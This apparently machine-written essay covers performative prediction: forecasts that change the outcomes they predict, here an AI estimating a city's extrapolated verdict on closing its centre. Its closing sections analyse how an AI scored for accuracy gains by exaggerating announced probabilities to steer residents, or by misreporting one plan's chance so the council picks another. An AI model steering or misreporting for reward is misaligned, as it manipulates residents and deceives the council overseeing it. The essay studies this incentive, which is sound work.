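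The vote was 1.3 points above the private figure after a forecast lead of 6.7, so the AI can learn from the miss that each point of lead added 0.2 points to the vote, not 0.4. It can't tell from this whether it misjudged the residents' belief or their wish to join the winning side. The distinction matters for the next forecast because belief may rise after a success or collapse after a scandal. The calculation also relies on the private figure of 54 percent, which nobody can observe once a forecast is out. A bandwagon magnifies any error in that figure, and with full belief, each point of error moves the self-consistent forecast by about 1.7 points.

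A forecaster who is unsure of the reaction may do better by aiming slightly off. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that guide a decision-maker whose response changes the outcome. If the forecaster knows the response exactly and wants the smallest squared error, the best forecast corrects for it in full and is unbiased. Uncertainty about the response creates a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the AI's best estimate of the bandwagon is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If it publishes a lead of x points, its expected squared error is

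(4 − 0.6x)² + 0.04x².

This is smallest when x is 6, so the AI would publish 56.0 percent while expecting a vote of 56.4 percent. A larger lead would remove the bias but make the result depend more on a reaction the AI doesn't know well.

Some reactions may be impossible to know in advance because they depend on things nobody has invented yet. In one of Harel's examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth, and is right that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer believes the prediction and invents a technology that can. Harel admits that people also invent things when nobody has made a forecast, so private predictions have this problem too. But a forecast can prompt inventions that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Shopkeepers who read that closure will win might devise a delivery scheme that changes everyone's mind about closure.

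Grunberg and Modigliani recognised an exception when people want above all to falsify a forecast. The forecaster is then like someone playing matching coins who must show their coin first. They thought this case had little practical importance. Harel suggests it may be more common in markets with price controls, where producers could deliberately cause a shortage to discredit the official who set the price. Such cases are hard to confirm, since the producers would hide what they were doing. An AI whose forecasts lead to action gives its opponents a similar motive to falsify them.

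### Forecasts that carry information

People may already know what a forecaster is about to announce. Muth argued in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961) that a public prediction has no substantial effect on a market unless it is based on inside information. If economic theory predicted prices better than growers did, somebody could profit by storing grain, farming, or selling forecasts to the growers. These opportunities would disappear only when the growers' average expectation matched the theory. In the wheat example, growers would then expect €200 from the start. The private and public predictions would be the same, so publishing €200 would change nothing.

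Even if an idealized resident's briefing omits the forecast, residents who reason very well and care how their neighbours will vote may work out the likely result for themselves. In the bandwagon example, they would settle near 56.7 percent without being told the forecast. Omitting it would then prevent only reactions to the announcement itself, such as resentment at a machine's prediction. But residents may not know enough about one another to guess well, and an AI with data on all of them would still have inside information.

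Inside information can even prevent a correct forecast from existing. In *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, Jordan (1980) took up Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 question in a model where people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

A simplified example, not Jordan's own, suggests how this can happen. A mild winter and a harsh one are equally likely, and only a forecaster and a few dealers know which is coming. If nobody else finds out, heating oil costs €100 in a mild winter and €110 in a harsh one. If everybody finds out, the newly informed people's trades cancel the difference, and oil costs €105 either way. If the forecaster publishes a different price for each winter, everybody can infer which winter is coming, so the price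 is €105 and at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. If the forecaster always publishes €105, nobody learns anything, so the price is €100 or €110 and the forecast is wrong in both winters.

The forecaster could ignore the weather data and announce an equal chance of €100 and €110. That forecast would be statistically correct, but it would leave out the most useful thing the forecaster knows. The 1954 theorem doesn't show that a more informative forecast can be correct, because even a tiny difference between the two figures reveals the winter and makes the price jump.

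The city's real residents could also learn from a forecast. If they expected an even split and read that 70 percent of their idealized selves favour closure, they may conclude that the traffic studies are better than they thought. Idealized residents have already read the studies, so they should learn less about streets from the figure, though they may still learn something about their neighbours.

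### People who keep revising their expectations

The forecaster in Palacio-Vera's model of "hermits" and "trackers" knows much less. This forecaster knows only how people's critical levels are distributed, not how people form expectations or how far they will believe a prediction. If people can't revise their expectations, that isn't enough to make either a private or a public prediction, unless the prediction is announced to a population of trackers who fully believe it.

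The forecaster's position improves if people act repeatedly and learn from the results. In the model, each person's expectation moves part of the way towards the last outcome:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation),

where α is above 0 and at most 1. If there are enough hermits, the outcome usually settles at a level that doesn't depend on what people first expected. A forecast of that level eventually comes true, however little people believed it at first. The exception is a population made up entirely of hermits who correct their errors in full, which keeps swinging back and forth.

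The half-believed forecast of 56.7 percent illustrates this. Suppose the city votes every month, residents react to the result they expect, and after each vote their expectations move halfway towards the actual result. Closure gets 55.3 percent in the first vote, 55.7 in the second and 56.0 in the third, and its support keeps rising towards 56.7. The forecast was wrong about the first vote but right about where the votes would settle.

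Palacio-Vera warns that this requires demanding conditions. There must be only one equilibrium, it must survive random disturbances, and people must reach it before it moves. The model also leaves out threshold effects, which an AI's own rule for acting can create. If a council puts up the barriers after the first vote, residents have no later rounds to learn from.

Partial belief is a greater obstacle when everyone is a tracker. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that 7/8 of people will cooperate, knowing that the true share will be half of whatever the forecast says. The public prediction is false, but the forecaster's private prediction of 7/16 is correct. Palacio-Vera infers that no correct public prediction is possible in such cases, but if R(p) = p/2, a forecast of zero comes true. More generally, trackers who move partway towards a forecast will fulfil one that matches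 what they already expect. The example does reveal the danger that a forecaster who knows exactly how far people will believe a figure can publish a false one to get a chosen outcome.

### A private outcome that nobody can observe

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem assumes that the forecaster already has a correct private prediction. Forecasters of wheat harvests and elections can learn from their errors by comparing their predictions with the results. Nobody will ever have a vote count from idealized residents to check a forecast against, and nobody can watch those residents react to a forecast. Most of the effort in forecasting an extrapolated verdict therefore goes into finding the correct private prediction.

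The requirement to know how far people believe a forecast is easier to meet for the idealized residents. The specification can state how reliable the AI's forecasts are and require these residents to hold true beliefs about this. It can't do the same for the real residents who hear the verdict. They can't check a claim about what they would want after a month's reflection, so they have to decide whether to trust the AI. Opponents of closure may be less willing to trust it than supporters, and the effect of publication would then depend on which side doubts the figure.

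If the AI keeps its verdict secret, people can't react to hearing it, but the AI must still predict how they will react when it carries the verdict out. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, separated people's reactions to a public statement from their reactions to being treated differently because of a private prediction. An AI can't use residents' responses to published polls to learn how they will react to barriers across their street.

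### How well AI models predict people's answers

Researchers can at least test whether AI models predict the answers that people actually give. They often use a "digital twin", a language model that answers as a particular person based on a detailed record of them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and surveyed them. In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5 used these records to predict answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

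| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly, in percent |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 |
| Always choosing the sample's commonest answer | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts only | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8 |
| A smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2 |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

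Personal records clearly helped with these questions, but not with economic games played for real money. In those games, the twins' average error was about the same as the error from guessing the sample average for everybody.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a less favourable result with 19 new preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. They built their twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's averaged only about 0.20, still above the 0.145 for demographic facts alone.

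Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency can make the model look more accurate than it is. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites digital twins that were right 71.7 percent of the time, which is 87.7 percent of the human benchmark. On the same kind of scale, the 72.8 percent that Park and colleagues found becomes 92 percent, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured an individual. In its tests on personality scores, many models' predictions stayed close to the population average.

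A council that only needs the majority's verdict could tolerate errors about individuals if they cancelled out, but they don't reliably do so. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes it about as informative as asking ten people. In a yes-or-no vote near 50 percent, an error of that size would be almost 18 percentage points. The fuller records that Park and colleagues used reduced the difference to 0.16 standard deviations on their survey questions, or about eight points in such a vote, but a difference of less than two points can change the city's decision.

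The models are also unreliable at predicting how people's answers change, which is what R describes. Park and colleagues had people and their simulations take part in the same five experiments. The simulations ranked the effects well by size, but even with the fullest records they exaggerated them by a median factor of 4.9. If an AI estimated a bandwagon effect of 0.4 from simulated residents when the true figure was 0.08, it would publish 56.7 percent, although the forecast that would come true is 54.3 percent. Five experiments are too few to establish a general correction, so the AI couldn't safely divide its estimate by five.

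Simulated people also varied less than real ones. The spread of their answers was 87 percent of the human spread when the simulations used the fullest records, and 70 percent when they used only demographic facts. This is a particular problem for CEV, which acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. A simulation that makes people look more alike than they are could lead the AI to act on agreement that doesn't exist.

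None of these studies tested idealized answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the interview-based results measure agreement with recorded answers and don't follow people over time. A model could predict everything residents say today and still fail to predict what a month of reflection would change. Simulated people also tend to behave "hyper-rationally" in economic games, which means that their choices are closer to those that earn the most money. This isn't a sign of idealization, because a more reflective person might well choose to earn less.

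The council could test part of the extrapolation on real people. It could record some residents' opinions, have the AI predict what those residents would think after a month of study and discussion, and keep the predictions sealed until the month is over. To test R as well, it could show different groups different hypothetical forecasts at the end. The AI's predictions would need to be more accurate than a simple rule such as "nobody changes their mind", and the test would cover only how a month changes the opinions of ordinary residents, who still reason less well than their idealized selves.

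## Checking whether the verdict is stable

Suppose the council has run those trials and found the same strong underdog effect as in the first examples, with a slope of −1.5. Without a forecast, 54 percent would vote for closure, so

R(p) = 0.54 − 1.5 × (p − 0.5).

Simon's argument guarantees that some forecast comes true, and solving the algebra gives 51.6 percent. But an AI might look for it more crudely, by making a forecast, seeing how people vote, and using that result as the next forecast. In this example, those forecasts move away from 51.6 percent.

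### How an error grows

| Round | Forecast, in percent | Vote, in percent | Forecast's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 48.0 | +2.4 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 57.0 | −3.6 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 43.5 | +5.4 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 63.8 | −8.1 |
| 5 | 63.8 | 33.4 | +12.2 |

The error is the forecast's distance from 51.6. By the ninth round the forecast reaches 100 percent and nobody votes for closure. After that, the forecasts swing between 0 and 100 forever.

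Each round multiplies the error by −1.5, which is the slope of R. The same reasoning works for any smooth reaction. Let p\* be the forecast that comes true, and suppose the AI misses it by a small amount e. Near p\* the graph of R is almost a straight line with some slope s, so

R(p\* + e) ≈ R(p\*) + s × e = p\* + s × e.

An error of e therefore becomes s × e after one round and sⁿ × e after n rounds. It shrinks toward zero if s is between −1 and 1, and grows if s is outside that range. Repeated forecasting thus converges when the slope of R at the fixed point is smaller than 1 in size. This is called the slope test, and it is inconclusive when the slope is exactly 1 or −1. If R is a straight line with a slope of −1, the forecasts keep missing by the same amount on alternating sides.

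A slope just inside the range passes the test, but convergence may be slow. Cutting an error to about a hundredth of its size takes five rounds with a slope of −0.4 and 44 rounds with a slope of −0.9.

The test also covers only small errors. Suppose residents ignored an error of up to one point, but reacted by three points for every point beyond that. A forecast of 52 would lead to 51.6, but after a forecast of 54, successive forecasts would still move further from 51.6. An AI that tried only small errors would call this verdict stable, so it should try some large ones too.

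### Moving only part of the way

The AI can avoid the runaway by moving only a fraction a of the way from each forecast to the result:

new forecast = p + a × (R(p) − p).

If the AI starts at 54 and moves 40 percent of the way to 48, it reaches 51.6 in one step. The new rule multiplies each error by 1 − a × (1 − s). In this city that is 1 − 2.5a, which is zero when a is 0.4. Any other fraction below 0.8 also leads to 51.6, but more slowly. The AI can estimate the slope from the first two rounds of the table, where the forecast fell by 6 points and the vote rose by 9.

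It could also forecast the average of all the results so far, which doesn't require knowing the slope. The forecasts would then be 54, 48, 52.5, 51.75 and 51.66. In the 1960s, economists studying price cycles found that this averaging settles down however steep the downward slope is. Each new result moves the average less than the one before, so the overshooting eventually stops.

Neither method can settle on a verdict where the bandwagon effect has a slope above 1. If each extra point in the forecast adds 1.5 points for closure, each step multiplies an error by 1 + 0.5a, which exceeds 1 for every positive fraction a. Smaller steps only slow the error's growth. An AI could still find the self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the range, as before, but after any small error, either method would move further away from it.

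### Whether the AI or the residents are updating

An AI that can simulate the residents can run all these rounds in private, so nobody sees the wild forecasts. It then publishes 51.6, and the figure comes true. If people react only to the published figure, publishing 51.6 again next year works just as well. The instability came from the AI's search method, so a better method removes it.

The problem is harder when the residents do the updating. Suppose the city votes every year, the AI publishes nothing, and residents expect last year's result to repeat. The numbers in the table are then real votes, and the AI can't stop the swings by calculating more carefully. The residents could stop them by revising their expectations less after each vote. If they move a fraction α of the way towards each new result, the earlier formula applies with α in place of a, and the swings die out when α is below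 0.8. Palacio-Vera's hermits, who swing back and forth forever if they fully correct their errors, are the borderline case, with a slope of −1.

A public forecast can stabilize the votes of people who would otherwise react only to last year's result. Suppose residents expect a figure halfway between the AI's forecast and the last vote. If the AI publishes 51.6 every year, each miss is three quarters as large as the one before, and the votes settle at 51.6. If it publishes 54 every year, the votes also settle, but at about 50.6. The results look steady, but the forecast is wrong every year and the self-consistent verdict never appears.

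How often the AI experiments in public therefore matters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 1954 terms to distinguish private updates to a model from public ones. In "greedy deploy", the forecaster releases the model after every small update, while in "lazy deploy" the forecaster gathers more data and refines the model before releasing it. Lazy deploy needs fewer releases but more data, and it converges faster when people react strongly. An AI that carries out its verdicts has another reason to use lazy deploy, because each release could mean putting the barriers up or taking them down.

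### Price cycles and a tempting mistake

Economists encountered this problem in farm prices. In the cobweb model, named for the shape the prices trace on a supply and demand graph, growers expect last year's price to repeat. A high price therefore leads to a large harvest, which lowers the price and leads to a small harvest the next year. In the wheat market described earlier, the slope of R is −0.5, so the price would run €180, €210, €195 and €202.50, approaching €200. If growers responded three times as strongly to the expected price, the slope would be −1.5 and the swings would grow.

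*Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* describes how the conditions for a stable market changed as economists revised their assumptions about what growers expect. Economists first assumed that growers expect last year's price, then that they adjust their expectations gradually, and later that they have rational expectations. A market's stability therefore depends on how people learn as well as on supply and demand.

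The theorem of 1954 concerned only whether a correct forecast exists. *Correct Public Prediction and the Stability of Equilibrium* (Devletoglou, 1961) connected that question with stability. In 1964, Rothschild added public forecasts to the cobweb model. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that in a locally stable market with a perfect forecast, the price swings shrink until the price reaches equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether growers believe the forecast fully or only in part. The city that hears 54 percent every year is a simple case of the same problem.

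The slope test helps show where Roger Buck misread the theorem. Buck argued that if the successive corrections converge, the forecaster "catches up with the agent" and a correct public prediction is possible. Grunberg and Modigliani called this an "admittedly tempting mistake" in their 1965 note. In the city, the corrections never converge, yet a forecast of 51.6 percent would come true the first time anyone published it. A correct forecast can therefore exist without convergence, which is only one way to find it. Buck's forecaster would also publish several false predictions before catching up, and people might stop believing them, which would change R.

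### Whether CEV would reach a steady state

Yudkowsky's remark that extrapolation can "iterate into a steady state" describes a search the AI runs in private. The sequence of ever wiser people and their definitions of wisdom can settle only under a condition like the slope test, which here means that a small difference between two definitions of wisdom must lead to a smaller difference in the next round.

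Nobody has measured whether the verdict would be stable. People who slightly overvalue severity might see its drawbacks more clearly after extrapolation and correct themselves. Or they might become more severe and choose an even more severe definition, a bandwagon effect with a slope above 1.

Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to climb "from the foothills of your current self", with each version of a person choosing the standard for the next. Small steps, such as moving 40 percent of the way, prevent overshooting but can't stop a drift that feeds on itself. They also add "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI is to track this distance and give more distant wishes less influence. If each round removes only 5 percent of the remaining error, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 90 rounds. By then the verdict might be too distant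 to have much influence.

Yudkowsky would have let the AI extrapolate until people's wishes agreed, try a different order of evaluation if they did not, and give up if that also failed. But people could agree in one round and disagree in the next, so the AI would have to run more rounds to see whether the agreement lasted.

### The retraining theorem

A single vote share is a simple forecast, whereas a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) and make a different prediction for each resident. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar test for such models in *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field of the same name. They studied retraining, in which developers release a model, collect data on how people behave while it is in use, fit a new model to those data, and repeat.

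Their theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β.

- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how much people's behaviour changes with the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε × d. The measure is the earth mover's distance: picture one distribution as a pile of earth, and count the least work it takes to reshape it into the other.
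- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the least curvature of the loss, which is the penalty for prediction errors. A large γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.
- **Smoothness, β,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

The proof tracks how the distance between two models changes in one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε × d. At the model that best fits the first data set, the slope of the loss is zero. Switching to the second data set changes that slope by at most β × ε × d. Because the slope changes by at least γ for each unit of distance, the best model for the second data set is at most β × ε × d / γ away. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated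 retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

Suppose the loss in the city example is half the squared error. Then γ and β are both 1, ε is the size of the slope of R, and the theorem's condition becomes the slope test, except that the limit has to hold everywhere and not just near the answer. This stricter condition rules out a second stable model.

The condition does not depend on the direction of the reaction, so an underdog effect of 1.5 and a bandwagon effect of 1.5 give the same result. Partial steps make retraining settle only in the underdog case. So if the condition fails, plain retraining may not settle, but another method still might.

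Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does. Their simplest example has a forecast θ between −1 and 1, an outcome y = εθ, and a loss of βyθ, which has no curvature in θ. A slightly positive forecast makes the outcome slightly positive, and the loss is then lowest at a forecast of −1. That forecast makes the outcome negative, so the loss is then lowest at 1. Retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however weakly people react. Weak reactions therefore don't ensure a stable verdict if the AI responds to every slight tilt in the outcome with an extreme forecast.

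### Knowing when to stop

An AI that polls a sample of residents, or simulates one, sees R only through random error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that with enough data in each round, retraining still reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there, although it may stop getting closer. For a single vote share, if each poll has a standard error of one point, the forecasts end up varying around the right figure by

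1 / √(1 − s²)

points. That is 1.1 points for a slope of −0.4 and 2.3 points for −0.9. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) deals with such noise in two phases. It first lets retraining settle, so that the starting model no longer matters, and then averages the later rounds.

Even without noise, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in practice people stop once the updates become smaller than some threshold. When convergence is slow, the updates can be that small while the forecast is still far from stable. Suppose a bandwagon effect has a slope of 0.95 and the latest update moved the forecast by only 0.1 points. The forecast is still 1.9 points from the stable value, because the remaining distance is 0.95 / 0.05 times the last step. If the council acts above 55 percent, an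 AI that stopped at 54 could report the wrong decision. Partial steps make this worse, since an AI that moves only 1 percent of the way each time makes tiny updates even when it is far from the answer.

### A stable model need not be the best one

A performatively stable model best fits the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. Their example of a biased coin shows the difference, here with illustrative numbers. If the forecast for heads is a neutral 50 percent, the coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads, and each point of forecast above 50 adds a quarter of a point.

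| Forecast of heads, in percent | True chance, in percent | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 63.3 (stable) | 63.3 | 0.2322 |
| 70.0 (optimal) | 65.0 | 0.2300 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast exaggerates by five points, but the exaggeration pushes the coin further from an even chance, and the small gain in predictability outweighs the error. A predictor that minimizes error can therefore do better by steering people, which the next section discusses. A council that publishes a figure as the residents' verdict should want the stable one, since the optimal figure is false.

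When people react weakly, the two models are close. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change with the data. An AI has no such guarantee when people's reactions jump. In a 2025 example by Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a figure just above it matches the outcomes on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting 0 or 100 percent would have reduced the error to 0.01.

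The forecaster would not find this out from the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". Checking stability requires only data collected under the current model, but finding a better model requires learning how people would behave under a different one. Asking residents years later whether they are content with the closed centre has the same weakness.

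### When people react strongly

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that retraining fails above the threshold because the problem itself is hard. Until then, it was unclear whether retraining was just a poor method. Once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The result holds even for a squared loss and linear reactions. The paper also proves, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that any method can need exponentially many rounds of model fitting.

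Having many parameters makes a self-consistent verdict hard to find. A council with one vote to forecast can repeatedly halve the range of possible results until it finds the answer. CEV would involve a vast number of questions whose answers affect one another, so it could have a self-consistent verdict that no practical search would find.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty to increase the curvature γ until the theorem's condition holds can destroy the equilibria one was looking for. In the city, suppose the AI penalizes distance from 50 percent as heavily as distance from the last result. Each new forecast is then halfway between the two, and the forecasts settle at 51.1 percent. But announcing 51.1 produces a vote of 52.3, so the forecast is wrong however often the AI repeats it. Partial steps avoid this problem because they stop changing the forecast only when it equals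 the result.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) get around the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They start with any "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If the forecaster picks one of the models from those rounds at random, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do much better on the data the mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people react. It also covers cases where several forecasters influence the same people, and cases where people react to the whole history of past models.

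That freedom matters because real reactions jump. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. In the earlier example, the council's rule of acting above 55 percent caused the same sort of jump.

One of the algorithms they cover retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. For a squared loss, this is the same as forecasting the average of all results so far, the method that took the city from 54 to 51.66 in five forecasts. In the city's case, the single forecast settles and the AI can publish it. Where only the mixture is stable, random forecasts still have the earlier drawback for a city that votes only once.

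Forecasters can also destabilise each other. Suppose the council's AI forecasts the vote on closure and a bus company's AI forecasts the vote on extra buses, with the reactions described earlier. Each vote depends only on the other forecast, so either AI would find a slope of zero if it tested its own forecast alone. But an error of one point in the bus forecast moves the closure vote by 0.4 points, and in the next round this moves the bus vote by −0.2 points. Errors therefore shrink to a fifth of their size every two rounds. If the two effects were 1.5 and −1 instead of 0.4 and −0.5, errors would be multiplied by −1.5 every two rounds, so they would keep growing in both forecasts even though each AI had found a slope of zero.

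*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves the general version for several predictors that retrain together. They converge to a single stable state if the spectral radius of their influence on one another is below 1. For a system like the one with closure and buses, the spectral radius is the long-run factor by which errors grow or shrink each round. The paper adds that convergence does not guarantee good performance.

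### Several stable verdicts

If the residents' bandwagon effect is 1.5 instead, forecasts of 0, 42 and 100 percent would each come true. The forecast of 42 fails the slope test because the slope there is 1.5. The forecasts of 0 and 100 both pass, because near them the vote is already at its limit and small changes in the forecast don't affect it. These two stable verdicts call for opposite decisions, and which one the AI reaches depends on where it starts. If it starts from the private figure of 54, its forecasts run 54, 60, 69, 82.5 and 100. If it starts from 40, they fall to 0.

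The starting point then determines the verdict. Yudkowsky accepted that even "a bird, chirping in the programmers' window" might affect which endpoint CEV reached. He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting points and endpoints, and estimate whether humane philosophers would think one of them clearly the best. But their opinion would be another extrapolated verdict. If it depended on which endpoint they expected the AI to choose, they might approve of whichever one they expected.

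Starting from the private figure is easier to defend, because it is the only one that no forecast has influenced. The AI would have to be sure whether that figure is above or below 42, the point that separates the two outcomes. An estimate of 54 leaves a margin of 12 points, but with an estimate of 43 and an error of two points, the true figure could be on either side. Even with a safe margin, the council should not read the final 100 percent as unanimous support, because only 54 percent wanted closure before the AI began announcing the level of support.

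## Rewarding the predictor without inviting it to steer people

The forecaster of the biased coin lowered its error by exaggerating, because the exaggeration made the coin more predictable. An AI that earns its reward by forecasting people accurately can do the same to them. Suppose it must announce the probability p that closure will win a vote, and that the announcement makes the true probability

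R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The only self-consistent forecast is 60 percent. Rewarding the AI after the vote for being close to the result doesn't get it to make that forecast.

### Why exaggeration pays

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward according to the forecast and what then happened. It is proper if reporting the true probability always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower. A common example penalizes squared error. The result counts as 1 if closure wins and 0 if it loses, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the forecast. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

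(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change q, so the best report is p = q. The usual guarantees about proper scoring rules depend on the forecaster being unable to change q. In the city, q depends on p, so the announcement affects both terms.

| Announced chance, in percent | True chance, in percent | Penalty for the miss | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
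|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80 | 70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total penalty is 0.3 − 0.1p, so the AI does best by announcing that closure is certain to win. Even a small exaggeration helps its score, because announcing 61% instead of 60% adds only 0.000025 to the penalty for the miss and cuts the penalty for unpredictability by about 0.001.

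Another strictly proper rule rewards the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers use the same measure to train language models to predict text. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, so the best announcement is lower, at about 82 percent, at which the true chance is 71 percent.

The problem is smaller when the AI forecasts a share of the vote. If the vote follows the response function exactly, only a self-consistent forecast has zero error, so the AI has no incentive to exaggerate. The incentive returns if the vote also varies at random and some forecasts make it vary less. It is strongest for yes-or-no questions, such as whether closure will win.

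### How far the best-scoring forecast can miss

The example reflects a general problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction makes a forecast that is not self-consistent score best, even when people react weakly and only one forecast is self-consistent. The paper also shows that, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100 percent, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent if the reaction is drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities, because a self-consistent forecast can score best only if the gain from a small exaggeration happens to be exactly zero.

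They also limited the damage. For squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast misses the true probability by at most

L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the steepest slope of the response function. In the city that allows a miss of 25 points for an announcement of 100 percent, and the actual miss is 20. The limit shrinks if people react less.

A forecast with a small error can still lead to a terrible outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, where publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would make the actual chance of a run match it. Under squared error, honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected penalty, 0.09, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. Their formula for the forecast's effect also implies that the AI would do better still by forecasting a run with certainty, which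 would make the chance of a run 94.6 percent and the expected penalty 0.054.

When there are only two outcomes, a designer can make the forecast's error as small as desired by using a rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. Under one such rule, the AI in the city would announce 62 percent, after which the true chance is 61. But that rule penalises a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way may become much worse at forecasting where the stakes are low, and they proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this defect. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest of them.

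No proper scoring rule can make forecasts arbitrarily accurate when there are three or more outcomes, so a council choosing among trams, cycle lanes and pedestrian streets can't rely on this fix. In 948 simulated reactions with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecasts were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent ones. These were toy reactions, all linear, and are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

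Whether a forecaster gains by exaggerating or understating depends on how the outcome responds to the forecast. The city's formula is a case of the "drift" described earlier in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The probability starts at a private 60 percent and moves halfway to whatever the AI announces. Drift rewards a forecaster for exaggerating. Under "reversion", where confident forecasts make a result less certain, a forecaster scores better by understating. The election favourite with a private chance of 90 percent had a self-consistent forecast of about 78 percent. A forecaster scored by squared error would instead announce about 70 percent, and the favourite's true chance would be 83 percent.

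Alan Chan, who wrote that paper, also considered audits. Suppose an auditor adds an expected penalty of c/2 times the squared distance from the honest figure. For c of at least 0.25, the AI in the city would announce

0.6 + 0.1/c.

That is 70 percent when c is 1 and 61 percent when c is 10, and it never reaches 60. Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat salary instead of paying for accuracy, so that the audit is the only incentive. This might suit a human expert, but Chan doubted that it would carry over to an algorithm. The auditor must also know roughly what the honest forecast was, and for an extrapolated verdict, finding that out is most of the original problem.

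### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the improvement from replacing one model with another into learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world as it is under the current model, while steering means changing the world so that the new model has less error.

Suppose the current forecast is 60 percent, which makes the chance of closure 60 percent and the expected error 0.24. If the chance stayed there, a forecast of 100 percent would have an expected error of 0.40, a loss of 0.16 in learning. But a forecast of 100 percent raises the chance to 80 percent, which lowers the expected error from 0.40 to 0.20, a gain of 0.20 from steering. Someone who sees only that the error fell from 0.24 to 0.20 could easily conclude that the new model has learned more about public opinion.

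Steering is worse when forecasts decide what happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example in which someone picks the action with the better forecast. In the city, suppose the AI forecasts whether residents would be content under each of two plans, and the true chance is 50 percent under plan A and 25 percent under plan B. If the AI is honest, the council picks A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the AI claims that A's chance is only 20 percent, the council picks B, so the false forecast for A is never tested. The forecast of 25 percent for B is correct, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19.

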